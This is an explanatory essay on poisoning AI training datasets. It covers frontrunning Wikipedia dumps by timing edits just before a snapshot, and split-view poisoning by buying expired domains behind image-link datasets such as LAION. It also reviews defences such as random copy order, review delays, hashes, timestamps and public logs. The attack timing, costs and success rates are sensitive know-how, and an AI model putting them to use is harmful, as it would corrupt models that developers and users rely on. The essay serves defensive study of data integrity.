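A Wikipedia editor can't choose the date of an edit the way the owner of a news site can choose the date on a page. Wikipedia's server records when each edit is saved using its own clock, so setting back the clock on the editor's laptop has no effect. The site keeps old versions of each page, called revisions, with their times, so anyone can look up when a sentence was added to an article.

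These accurate dates did not protect datasets built from Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could get text into these datasets without faking any date. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape the live site, so dataset builders use the snapshots, called "dumps", that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, publishes. A dump contains the text each article had when it was copied, so a false sentence that is online at that moment stays in the dump even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

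Carlini and colleagues call the attack frontrunning. The attacker edits a page shortly before it is copied, so that the new text gets into the dump before anyone reverts the edit (restores the earlier version).

### A correct date on a false sentence

In a hypothetical example, an article was created on 5 May 2009. At 10:12 on 1 June 2022, someone adds a false sentence. The dump process copies the article at 10:30, and another editor reverts the change at 10:40. A dataset builder could date the copied article in three ways.

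| Date used | In the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First revision of the article | 5 May 2009 | Backdates the false sentence by 13 years |
| Latest revision in the dump | 1 June 2022, 10:12 | Correct for the false sentence, but makes the rest of the article look new |
| Date of the dump | 1 June 2022 | Correct to the day for the false sentence, but the same for every article |

The dump date is the easiest to use. For example, Meddies, a collection of Wikipedia articles in several languages, gives one dump date, 28 June 2026, for 14,789,988 articles.

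The exact time of 10:12 doesn't help a dataset builder recognise the sentence as false. The revert at 10:40 would help, but the dump can't include it because it happened after the copy.

The Community Data Science Collective (2026), which maintains a tool for reading dumps, warns that dumps show page titles as they were at the time of export. If someone renames a page, all its old revisions appear under the new title, so a title from 2026 can appear on text from 2009. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift*, a page on Wikimedia's public task tracker, the stored edit history is also "not entirely immutable", and few people have investigated how it changes.

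### What 18 months of edits showed

Wikipedia has long been an important source of training text. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile.

At the time of the study, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several processes ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in order of ID number. A full run took nearly a day. Its speed changed little from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia published its progress, so an outsider could estimate when the run would reach a given article.

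Most vandalism on Wikipedia disappears quickly, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be reverted long before the next dump. But an attacker who knows roughly when a page will be copied needs the edit to survive only until then.

Carlini and colleagues measured the risk without editing Wikipedia, because they considered test vandalism unethical. They estimated when each article had been copied by comparing the edits in past dumps with the full edit history. Most of their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the estimated copying times, which were themselves uncertain by about another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to predict the true copying time to within about an hour.

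They then looked at how long bad edits last, using all edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They recognised reverts by typical phrases in editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit just before it. About 32% of the reverts came more than an hour after the edit before them. The true delays may be longer, because an editor sometimes removes vandalism that is several edits old.

Carlini and colleagues combined the two measurements to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time the article might have been copied and survived until the latest. The 6.5% is an average chance of success across all articles, so it does not identify which articles are vulnerable.

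The 6.5% estimate could be too high or too low. Carlini and colleagues expected a real attacker to fall well below it because Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans suspicious accounts and IP addresses. They also used the timing that would have worked best in the period they studied, which a real attacker could only estimate from earlier dumps. But they allowed just one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after a revert. Their sample of revert delays also leaves out bad edits that nobody reverted.

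Rate limits and bans matter because an attacker would need to make many edits quickly. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of success, getting 250 into one dump would take roughly 3,850 edits in about a day. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 174,012 edits to English Wikipedia on 15 March 2026. The attack would have made up about 2% of that day's edits, which editors would probably notice. The 250 edited articles also might not have the same effect as 250 documents written entirely by the attacker.

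### Smaller Wikipedias

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimated share of articles at risk ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the copying times are easier to predict.

A low estimate can understate the risk to a Wikipedia. The method uses edits to narrow down when each article was copied, so on a site with few edits it leaves a wide range of possible times. The strict test then counts few attacks as successful. Carlini and colleagues think this explains the very low estimates for some small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones.

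Wikipedias in other languages also matter because those languages have less text from other sources. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. As with English, Carlini and colleagues thought that bans and rate limits would prevent poisoning on the scale of these estimates.

They told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem and suggested two defences. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before they released the paper.

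### Copying articles in a random order

If Wikimedia copied articles in a random order, an attacker could not tell when the run would reach a particular one. To be sure of getting a change into the dump, they would have to keep it online for the entire run.

Carlini and colleagues put the average time before editors catch vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the run takes 24 hours and each article's turn comes at a random time, the chance that a bad edit is not online at that moment is:

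1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

They report this as 89.5% of articles protected. The calculation assumes the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the change after a revert.

The remaining 10.5% and the 6.5% estimated for the existing order rest on different assumptions, so the higher figure doesn't show that random copying would make things worse. The 6.5% comes from a test that resolves every doubt about timing against the attacker, while the 10.5% comes from a simple average. It is probably fairer to compare the 10.5% with the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour, since an attacker who can predict the copy to within an hour needs an edit to survive about that long. On that basis, a random order would reduce the risk by about two-thirds.

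The protection may also be somewhat lower than 89.5%, because the average revert delay of 2.5 hours looks too low. In the same data, about 10% of reverts take more than a day, and these alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average. Another 22% take between an hour and a day.

A random order helps less when the run is short. With the same average delay, a three-hour run would protect only about 17% of articles, and a run of 2.5 hours or less would protect none. Small Wikipedias would therefore have to slow down their copying as well as randomize the order, and they may take longer to catch vandalism.

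### Holding a dump for review

The second defence is to copy the articles and wait before releasing the dump. If a trusted editor reverts a change during the wait, Wikimedia applies the revert to the copy too. Exact edit times help because they show which edits came shortly before the copy and which reverts followed.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for review from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would get through. Users would get the dump a day later, which hardly matters to someone who trains a model over several months.

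Only changes by trusted editors should count during the wait. Otherwise an attacker could use the wait to delete good text from the copy or add more bad text.

Both defences force the attacker to keep a change online for longer. Wang and Feizi's limits on the duration of an attack rest on a similar idea, but are measured in months, while a review period adds hours or days. By Wang and Feizi's measure, an attack that poisons a single dump lasts one month, whether the edits stay online for ten minutes or two days.

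A review period and a vote among models could work together. An operator could train one model on each month's dump and have 24 of them vote. If editors revert a change soon after a dump copies it, the change appears only in that dump and can affect only one vote, but a change that nobody notices stays in every later dump and eventually reaches all 24 models. The review period would remove many of the short-lived changes before training, and the vote could outweigh some of those that remain. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and nobody seems to have tested the combination. A developer who trains one model on one dump doesn't have the protection of a vote, even if every edit time is correct.

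Neither defence stops a patient attacker completely. Carlini and colleagues point out that bad edits last longer in articles and languages that get less attention from editors. An attacker could also make edits that influence a model but look correct to human readers, so editors would have no reason to revert them.

### One dump a month since 2026

Wikimedia has changed its dumps considerably since the study, mostly to make them easier to maintain and more reliable. It moved the existing jobs to new infrastructure on 1 July 2025. File names in the discussion of *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025), a bug report about one of the early dumps after the move, show that Wikimedia still divided articles into blocks by ascending ID number. The file names don't prove that the jobs copied articles in that order, but they give no sign of a random order.

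Wikimedia has also built a second dump system, called Dumps 2 or MediaWiki Content File Exports. The older system goes through the wiki page by page when it makes a dump. The new one continuously collects edits in a large internal table, makes them available hourly, and corrects errors with a daily check, according to a February 2026 comment on Wikimedia Phabricator. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a second table, updated daily, that holds the current revision of every page. Wikimedia makes the public files from these tables.

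The order in which the new system writes its files may no longer matter much. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes a test in which exporting English Wikipedia's full history took about 26 hours. If the export reads a fixed state of the table, it leaves out any edit made during those hours, even to an article the job has not yet reached. An attacker would then need to predict when the table last takes in edits before the export. No published study seems to have measured whether an outsider could do that.

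The schedule is still public. The engineers deliberately kept the old system's timing for the new one, exporting all pages on the 1st and doing a smaller run in the middle of the month. On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish the new files and to drop the mid-month run from both systems (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026)). The dump due on 20 January did not appear, and users complained that nobody had warned them. Wikimedia also used to produce the database tables that accompany the text on the 1st and 20th, but now does so only on the 1st, as a staff member confirms in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*.

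The switch to monthly dumps doesn't clearly make poisoning harder or easier. An attacker gets 12 opportunities a year instead of 24, but a bad edit that gets in stays in the latest dump for about a month instead of 9 to 19 days.

The older system is still in use. An August 2026 copy of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* recommends the new exports over the older XML dumps, but in the discussion of the January decision, a Wikimedia engineer wrote that there was no plan to remove the older file of current articles and templates. That file is convenient for training because it leaves out most discussion pages and old revisions. It still comes from the older process, so the 2023 findings may still apply to it, although the new infrastructure could have changed the timing.

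### Checks for completeness, not for vandalism

Wikimedia's engineers don't describe a random order or a review period for either system. The original plan, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, allowed a delay of up to two days before the files came out. That is longer than the one-day delay Carlini and colleagues suggested, but a delay removes a bad edit only if someone applies the reverts made in the meantime.

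In the new system, a regular job compares the collected edits with Wikipedia's databases to find missing or mismatched revisions, according to a 2024 status report on Wikimedia Phabricator. A false sentence passes this check if the system copied it correctly.

Each new export also comes with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. These protect against faulty downloads and tampering with the file on another server. They do not prevent frontrunning, because the false sentence is already in the file when Wikimedia computes the hash.

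The purpose of the dumps may help explain why there is no review. According to a project description on Wikimedia Phabricator, their primary goal is the "right to fork", meaning anyone can copy Wikipedia and continue it elsewhere. That requires a complete and faithful copy. A few vandalised articles do little harm to a fork because its editors can fix them, but a model trained on the dump keeps what it learned from them.

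### Removing reverted edits after release

A dataset builder can filter out reverted edits without waiting for Wikimedia to add a review period. Someone who wants Wikipedia as it stood on 1 June can download the full history a month later and see which changes editors have since reverted. In the invented example, the later history shows the revert at 10:40, so the builder can replace the poisoned revision with the one before it. This wouldn't remove the poisoned text from copies of the article that enter the training set through web crawls.

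The data and tools for this already exist. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a dataset, updated monthly, that lists the revisions of Wikimedia's wikis and marks those that editors reverted. A tool from the Community Data Science Collective can also extract each revision's time and revert status from a history dump.

How long to wait is less clear. xcollazo analysed 467 million reverted edits from all of Wikimedia's wikis, going back to their beginnings.

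| Time until the revert | Share of reverted edits |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% |
| Up to 7 days | 61.7% |
| Up to 30 days | 70.1% |
| Up to 90 days | 77.1% |
| Up to 1 year | 86.6% |
| More than 1 year | 13.4% |

These delays are much longer than in Carlini and colleagues' data, where editors made 90% of reverts within a day. But xcollazo counted every return to an exact earlier version of a page, whatever the reason. The wikis with the most late reverts are all Wiktionaries, Wikimedia's dictionaries. In the Norwegian Nynorsk Wiktionary, 99.6% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit. This looks more like automated maintenance than editors discovering old vandalism.

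The figures suggest that the 90% estimate for English Wikipedia may not hold for other wikis, but they don't show that a one-day wait would miss almost half of all poisoned edits. Before choosing a waiting period, a builder could measure the delays separately for each language, leaving out routine maintenance. A longer wait is little trouble for a builder who needs an older version of Wikipedia anyway, but one who wants the latest text has to accept more edits that nobody has had time to check.

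## LAION image links: old dates on content that can change

Everyone who downloads the same Wikipedia dump gets the same text, but many image datasets can give different users different pictures. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-400M in 2021 as a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each. Users have to download the pictures from the original websites. The list has one date, but each user's pictures date from when that user downloaded them.

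Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for publishing links instead of pictures. The pictures linked in LAION-5B, a later list with about five billion entries, would take up several hundred terabytes.

The makers of such a list search Common Crawl's archives for image tags, which contain a picture's address and often a short description. They download the pictures, filter them, and publish the addresses and descriptions of those that remain. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in these datasets, notes that whoever owns an address can later replace or remove the picture.

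Suppose a crawler records an image link in March 2021, the dataset's makers download the picture in June, and they publish the list of links in August. A laboratory downloads the pictures from that list in October 2026. The three 2021 dates apply to the address and the caption, but the picture the laboratory receives may have been at that address since 2021 or only since the day before.

### Old links on expired domains

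Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address. Website owners rent their domain names and lose them if they stop paying. Whoever registers an expired domain next controls what people later download from its old addresses. The captions don't change, because they are stored in the list.

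In May and August 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table shows six of the 13 datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Pictures an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
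| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but a new one can be vulnerable on the day it is released. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000, were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

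At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for about $60. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 41,000 pictures, far more than an attack may need. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, kept the original captions and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 pictures, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

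People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. The team bought six expired domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests, but returned only error messages. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. The researchers looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures. In CC3M, they found one such domain, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 175 million pictures had changed between November 2021 and April 2022, by a strict measure that probably counts many harmless edits. The researchers checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most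 changes, and none looked malicious. This was a small sample of more than four million domains, and the search ended in 2022.

If a defence sorts samples by birth date, a picture swapped in behind an old link gets the link's old date, even though every date in the list is correct. A new Flickr upload can appear only as old as the attacker's oldest account, while a swapped picture can appear as old as the links on the domains for sale. If an operator trains one model on each of the last 24 months and dates each picture by when Common Crawl first recorded its link, an attacker could buy domains with links from 13 of those months. In the worst case, the attacker could then overturn a unanimous vote of the 24 models within a day. This follows from the method, but nobody seems to have tested it.

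### Link datasets in 2025 and 2026

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION took down the original LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and replaced it in August 2024 with a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The cleaned version omits 2,236 links and still has about 5.5 billion entries, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Its release date is much later than the dates of its links.

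Hong and colleagues studied a newer list, DataComp CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion entries from crawls between 2014 and 2022. Its makers could download every picture in March 2023. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried a random sample of 12.8 million links, and 21.4% failed. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in another 19%, the website refused access.

The danger comes from links that still work but return something new, since a failed link can't poison a model. A failure rate doesn't measure this, and some common ways of repairing a dataset don't address it. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 entries from a cleaned LAION list and kept only links that responded. That check doesn't exclude expired domains that have been bought by someone else, because they respond again as soon as the new owner sets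 up a server.

*Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, another dataset that supplies only links. To get exactly 100,000 images, the team's software replaced each failed download with another link from the 1.7 million remaining. It also checked that each file had arrived complete, which catches a broken file or an error page but presumably not a different picture at the same link. Two teams that follow this procedure in different months will get different datasets with the same name and the same number of images.

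Developers increasingly replace the old captions as well. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write new captions for about 325 million DataComp pictures. Recaptioning probably weakens the attack that Carlini and colleagues tested, which relied on a mismatch between the new picture and its old caption. But it also gives the attacker some influence over the new caption, since the model writes it from whatever picture the link now returns.

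Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) used the same design for text in *RefinedGAW*. They collected 122 million documents from 26 crawls of German university websites between 2012 and 2025. They published addresses, capture times and descriptions but not the text, because European copyright law leaves it unclear whether they may redistribute it. On 3 August 2026, they tested how much of the text a user could still recover.

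| Share of records | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| The download still works | 36% | 40% |
| The text is nearly the same | 9% | 25% |
| The text is identical | 5% | 8% |

The middle row is a weighted average of the results for two quality groups. Availability fell sharply with age, from 75% of web pages from the June 2025 crawl to 19% of those from February 2013. An outsider is unlikely to be able to buy a university's domain, so almost all the changes are probably routine.

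A dataset can store images instead of linking to them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes one that keeps its own copies because other people can change what a link returns. Its makers can do this because the images are in the public domain. If they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spares, so the dataset can still change, but not through an outside website owner.

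### How a hash detects a new picture

If a dataset can't include the pictures, it can include a cryptographic hash of each one. The dataset's makers compute the hash when they first download the picture and publish it with the link. A user's software later computes the hash of the file it receives and rejects the file if the two hashes differ. An attacker who buys the domain can't produce a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash.

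Before Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of faces, had hashes of their pictures, and most of the popular download scripts ignored them. The LAION-5B lists included hashes of each picture's address and caption, but not of the picture itself. After the report, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their pictures: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

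Dataset publishers still don't always include hashes. Hong and colleagues list an image hash among CommonPool's metadata, and RefinedGAW has hashes of its text. But MMC4, OBELISC and the image links in Falcon RefinedWeb had none, though all came out in 2023, after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper.

The main drawback of checking hashes is that websites often change files for harmless reasons. They may resize a picture or save it in a more compact format, and either changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 download of CC3M with what the same links returned in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have rejected 1.8 million available pictures and left a third of the original dataset.

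COYO-700M uses a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to a picture better because the hash changes little when the picture does. However, an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original, so the hash protects against accidental changes better than against attacks.

What the makers hash also matters. RefinedGAW's hashes cover the extracted text, which for PDFs comes from an AI model reading images of the pages. About 23% of the PDF records still led to exactly the same file, but the model often read it slightly differently the second time, so only 8% reproduced the stored text. A hash of the original file would have accepted the full 23%.

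A defence based on dates could still use pictures that fail the match. The operator could give matching pictures the date of the original download and all the others the date of the new one. In CC3M, 1.1 million pictures would keep their 2018 date and 1.8 million would be dated 2023. With one-month models, an attacker's new pictures could affect only the model for the month of the new download. This is an inference from how hashes and the vote work, and such a large batch of recent pictures might cause other problems.

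The rule works only if the hashes are as old as the dates. Carlini and colleagues say they didn't have the original files for LAION-400M, and they don't describe how LAION computed the hashes it added. A hash computed from a 2023 download matches the picture that was online in 2023, even if that picture had already replaced the one from 2021. The hash contains no date, so anyone who can edit the list can put a new hash beside an old date.

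### Signed timestamps and public logs

A signed timestamp is a statement by an independent party that a given hash existed at a given time. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get one:

1. The dataset's makers compute the hash of the complete list, including the hashes of the pictures.
2. They send this one hash to a timestamping authority, which never sees the list.
3. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs the hash and the time together.
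4. The makers keep the signed statement with the list.
5. Years later, a user computes the list's hash again and checks the authority's signature. If both match, the list existed by the stated time.

A forger who writes a list in 2026 can't get a timestamp from 2021 without the timestamping authority's help. But users have to trust the authority's clock and its honesty, and anyone who steals its signing key can sign any date.

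A public append-only log reduces the need for trust, because outsiders can check that its operator hasn't rewritten the past:

1. The operator adds each new hash to the end of the log.
2. It combines all the entries into a single summary hash, which would change if anyone altered, removed or inserted an earlier entry.
3. It publishes the summary regularly, and outsiders save copies.
4. Each time the log grows, the operator supplies a short proof that the new version still contains all the old entries in the same order. Outsiders check the proof against the summary they saved.

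Carlini and colleagues recommend a public log for the links, captions and hashes in large datasets, modelled on the logs that record websites' security certificates. The operator of such a log could not add a false entry to its 2021 section without contradicting summaries that other people already have. Git's chain of commit hashes gives similar protection to anyone who saved the old hashes. A public log would also make it harder for a dishonest or hacked maintainer to give different users different lists.

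Like a crawler's capture, both methods set a latest possible date for a file's creation, so they prevent later backdating. They don't show that the file was new when it was timestamped, since anyone can timestamp a photograph from 1890 today. They also don't show that it is harmless, because a poisoned file gets a valid timestamp like any other.

A timestamp can also be much earlier than the birth date. Suppose an attacker writes poisoned articles in 2026, timestamps their hashes, and publishes the articles in 2028. The timestamps are correct, but no collector could have found the articles before 2028. If an operator used the timestamps as birth dates, the attacker could spread the poison across two years of dates without anyone seeing it until 2028. The attacker would still have to start in 2026 and keep adding timestamps, which takes more patience than typing in a false date. A collector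 that timestamps its own downloads avoids this problem because it timestamps only items it has already collected.

### A sealed copy of PubMed

PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, gives a practical example. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tests a program that tries to predict which research topics will grow. To show later that nobody had changed the predictions or the data, Gracia sealed both:

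1. On 18 August 2026, Gracia froze a copy of PubMed's yearly release, which had 1,334 files and 39,994,988 records.
2. Gracia made a list of the files with their sizes and dates, and computed the list's SHA-256 hash.
3. That hash went into a further list with the hashes of other files, which Gracia calls a manifest.
4. A service called OpenTimestamps recorded the manifest's hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public log that many independent computers maintain.

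Anyone with the OpenTimestamps proof can check that the manifest existed when Bitcoin recorded it, without relying on a timestamping authority. Gracia's earliest public proof is from 1 September 2026, two weeks after the freeze. The manifests themselves are not public, so an outsider needs Gracia's permission to check that the hash of the PubMed list is in one of them.

There may be another gap, because Gracia mentions file sizes and dates but not a separate hash for each of the 1,334 files. If the list has no such hashes, someone could alter a file without changing its size or date, and the list's hash would still match. A dataset maker who copies this method should hash every file.

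The database changes enough to make a frozen copy necessary. On 7 October, Gracia downloaded all the updates since the yearly release, whose coverage in practice ends in January 2026. The updates replaced 1,301,505 existing records, or about 3% of the snapshot, added 1,217,031 new ones and deleted 2,326. The publication date that Gracia's program uses changed in 18,474 of the revised records.

Gracia then ran the same program on the updated data, with the same cutoff of 30 June 2025. It selected the same 20 topics, but eight changed rank. The effect is small, but without the frozen copy, nobody could reproduce the original ranking exactly or tell whether the program or the data had changed.

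The seal doesn't show what PubMed looked like before the freeze. The snapshot contains articles from 2006 with a subject label that PubMed's indexers created only in 2019. A researcher who treated these records as data from 2006 would be using information added later, as with an updated news page. The snapshot also includes records with publication dates in 2027, because journals release some articles ahead of their official date. For these records, the seal is more informative than the publication date because it shows that they already existed in 2026.

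Sealing also doesn't stop someone from making many predictions and revealing only those that come true. Gracia withdrew earlier versions of four prediction lists because they contained the same topic more than once. The withdrawn versions' timestamps remain in Bitcoin, and Gracia declares each withdrawal in a later manifest. An attacker could similarly timestamp thousands of versions of a poisoned file and publish only the most useful ones.

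### Web archives as witnesses

Few pictures behind old links have a hash or timestamp from when the link was collected. A web archive can sometimes provide the missing evidence. If the Wayback Machine saved a picture in 2021 and the link still returns an identical file, the picture existed in 2021.

Often there is no such copy. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the failed CommonPool links and found records for only 21.3% of them. *SWARM* (2026) describes a dataset of web pages for detecting Russian propaganda. Its team used the Wayback Machine when a page would not load, but recovered only some of the missing pages. A recovered page can be older or newer than the one the researchers wanted, so they need to keep its capture date.

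An archived page can also mislead when the archive's own records are intact. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that attackers could change what visitors to the Wayback Machine saw without breaking into the archive. Replayed pages can mix files from different dates, and some files could come from the live web, so an attacker who controlled the source of one such file could alter how an old page appeared. The researchers also built a prototype browser tool to protect visitors.

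Single pictures are safer than whole pages because each is only one file. But when an archive has no copy from the requested date, it may return the nearest one. A request for a picture from 2021 could then return a capture from 2026, after the domain changed owners. A collector should use the capture date of the file it receives, not the date it asked for, and save the file's hash with that date.

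## Common Crawl: capture dates, first-seen dates and old text

Common Crawl attaches a capture date to every page it fetches. Each of its monthly crawls covers 2 to 3 billion web addresses, and most training datasets for language models draw on these crawls, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026).

A page's owner can't backdate a capture, but the capture date doesn't show how old the text was when it was captured. In a crawl from August 2026, a post written days earlier and a post from 2009 both have capture dates in August 2026.

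### From the crawler's clock to the training set

Common Crawl's files record when each download began, but datasets often keep only a rougher date. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) lists some files whose names give a period from 22:35 on 27 May 2023 to 01:35 on 28 May. Their crawl is called 2023-23, after the 23rd week of 2023, but that week began on 5 June. If a dataset keeps only the crawl's name, these pages seem to have been captured at least a week later than they were.

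C4, an early web dataset, comes from a single crawl in April 2019, so all its text has the same crawl date. FineWeb, a newer and much larger dataset, groups its English pages by crawl, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), a study of state media in training data.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for models that keep learning as new data arrives. It labels 114 crawls by the month in which Common Crawl released them, from May 2013 to July 2024. Of the 135 months in that period, 21 have no crawl, so a page published in one of them always gets a later label, which makes it look slightly newer than it is.

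Dolma has two optional dates, one for when the content was created and one for when it was added to the dataset. A capture date falls between them. Suppose a blogger writes a post in 2019, Common Crawl first fetches it in August 2026, and a dataset's makers add it in November. If they put the capture date in the creation field, the post looks seven years too new. If they use the date on the page, they are trusting the blogger to have dated the post correctly. Anyone who relies on the creation field needs to know which of these dates it contains.

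### Pages that wait years for a first capture

Across all of Common Crawl's archives, a page's first-seen date is the date of its earliest capture. Each crawl covers only part of the web, so that capture may come long after the page was published.

Paris and colleagues model this as repeated sampling. In the simplest version, every crawl fetches a random fraction c of all pages. If a page stays online, the chance that it is still missing from the archive after n crawls is:

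(1 − c)ⁿ

If each crawl fetched a hypothetical 25% of pages, about 3% of those that stayed online would still have no capture after 12 crawls. At a hypothetical 5% per crawl, 54% would have none.

Paris and colleagues analysed Common Crawl's data for 2020 to 2025 by domain and found that the simple model did not fit. The fit improved when they separated a core of domains that every crawl reaches from the other domains, which crawls reach only some of the time. Even among those other domains, the chance of a visit varied. Long delays are therefore most likely for obscure sites. An attacker's new site is also obscure, so a late first capture is only weak evidence that a page's date is false.

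Capture dates can still show what a text cannot contain. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated how often their detectors mistake human writing for AI writing by using crawls from before 2022, when very little text on the web came from AI. A page captured in 2021 can't contain text from ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, but a page captured after that can, even if it displays a 2021 date.

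They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited. This share covers all pages in the crawl, including many that are years old. The share among pages written in August 2026 could be quite different, and we can't calculate it from capture dates alone.

### Removing duplicates chooses the date

Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly. Dataset makers remove repeated copies because they waste computing power and make models more likely to memorise text. The text's capture date then depends on which copy they keep.

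When Okazaki and colleagues found near-duplicate pages, they kept the one with the latest capture date. They split each page into overlapping fragments of five characters and estimated the similarity of two pages by dividing the number of fragments they shared by the number that appeared in either. This method recognises two pages with a similarity of 0.9 as duplicates 92.5% of the time. Removing duplicates cut the corpus from 646 million pages to 186 million, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. Much of the removed text is presumably still in the corpus, but with a later date.

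In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked only for exact copies in RedPajama-V2, a dataset built from 84 crawls between 2014 and 2023. They went from the newest crawl to the oldest, marking a document as a duplicate if its text had already come up. They used a Bloom filter, a compact record that shows whether a text has probably appeared before, but not where. They set its error rate to 1%, so it also marked a few documents that had no duplicate. Removing duplicates reduced the better-quality part of the dataset from 32.8 billion documents to 20.8 billion.

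The raw dataset still contains the older copies, so a user who wants first-seen dates can compare the texts again and keep the oldest copy. The duplicate markers are not enough for this, because they don't link an old copy to its newer match.

For TiC-LM, Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each month. They worried that matching across months might remove an updated page in which only a few important facts had changed. They also wanted to process each month without using any later data, as someone at the time would have had to. For the same reason, they left out a standard quality filter trained on data from every month.

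Li and colleagues also mention the option of comparing each new month with the earlier ones and removing whatever has already appeared, as the TiC-CLIP team did for pictures and captions. This keeps the oldest copy, so its date is the first-seen date.

The table applies each rule to an invented article that Common Crawl captures in June 2019, June 2022 and June 2025, although the Japanese corpus, RedPajama-V2 and TiC-LM all stop before 2025. The last column shows the results if the owner adds one sentence to the article in 2024.

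| Rule | If the article never changes | If the owner adds a sentence in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest near-duplicate (Japanese corpus) | One copy, dated 2025 | One copy, dated 2025, with the new sentence |
| Keep the newest exact copy (RedPajama-V2) | One copy, dated 2025 | The original, dated 2022, and the edited version, dated 2025 |
| Remove duplicates only within a month (TiC-LM) | Three copies, dated 2019, 2022 and 2025 | Three copies with the same dates, the last with the new sentence |
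| Keep the oldest exact copy | One copy, dated 2019 | The original, dated 2019, and the edited version, dated 2025 |
| Keep the oldest near-duplicate | One copy, dated 2019 | The original, dated 2019, without the new sentence |

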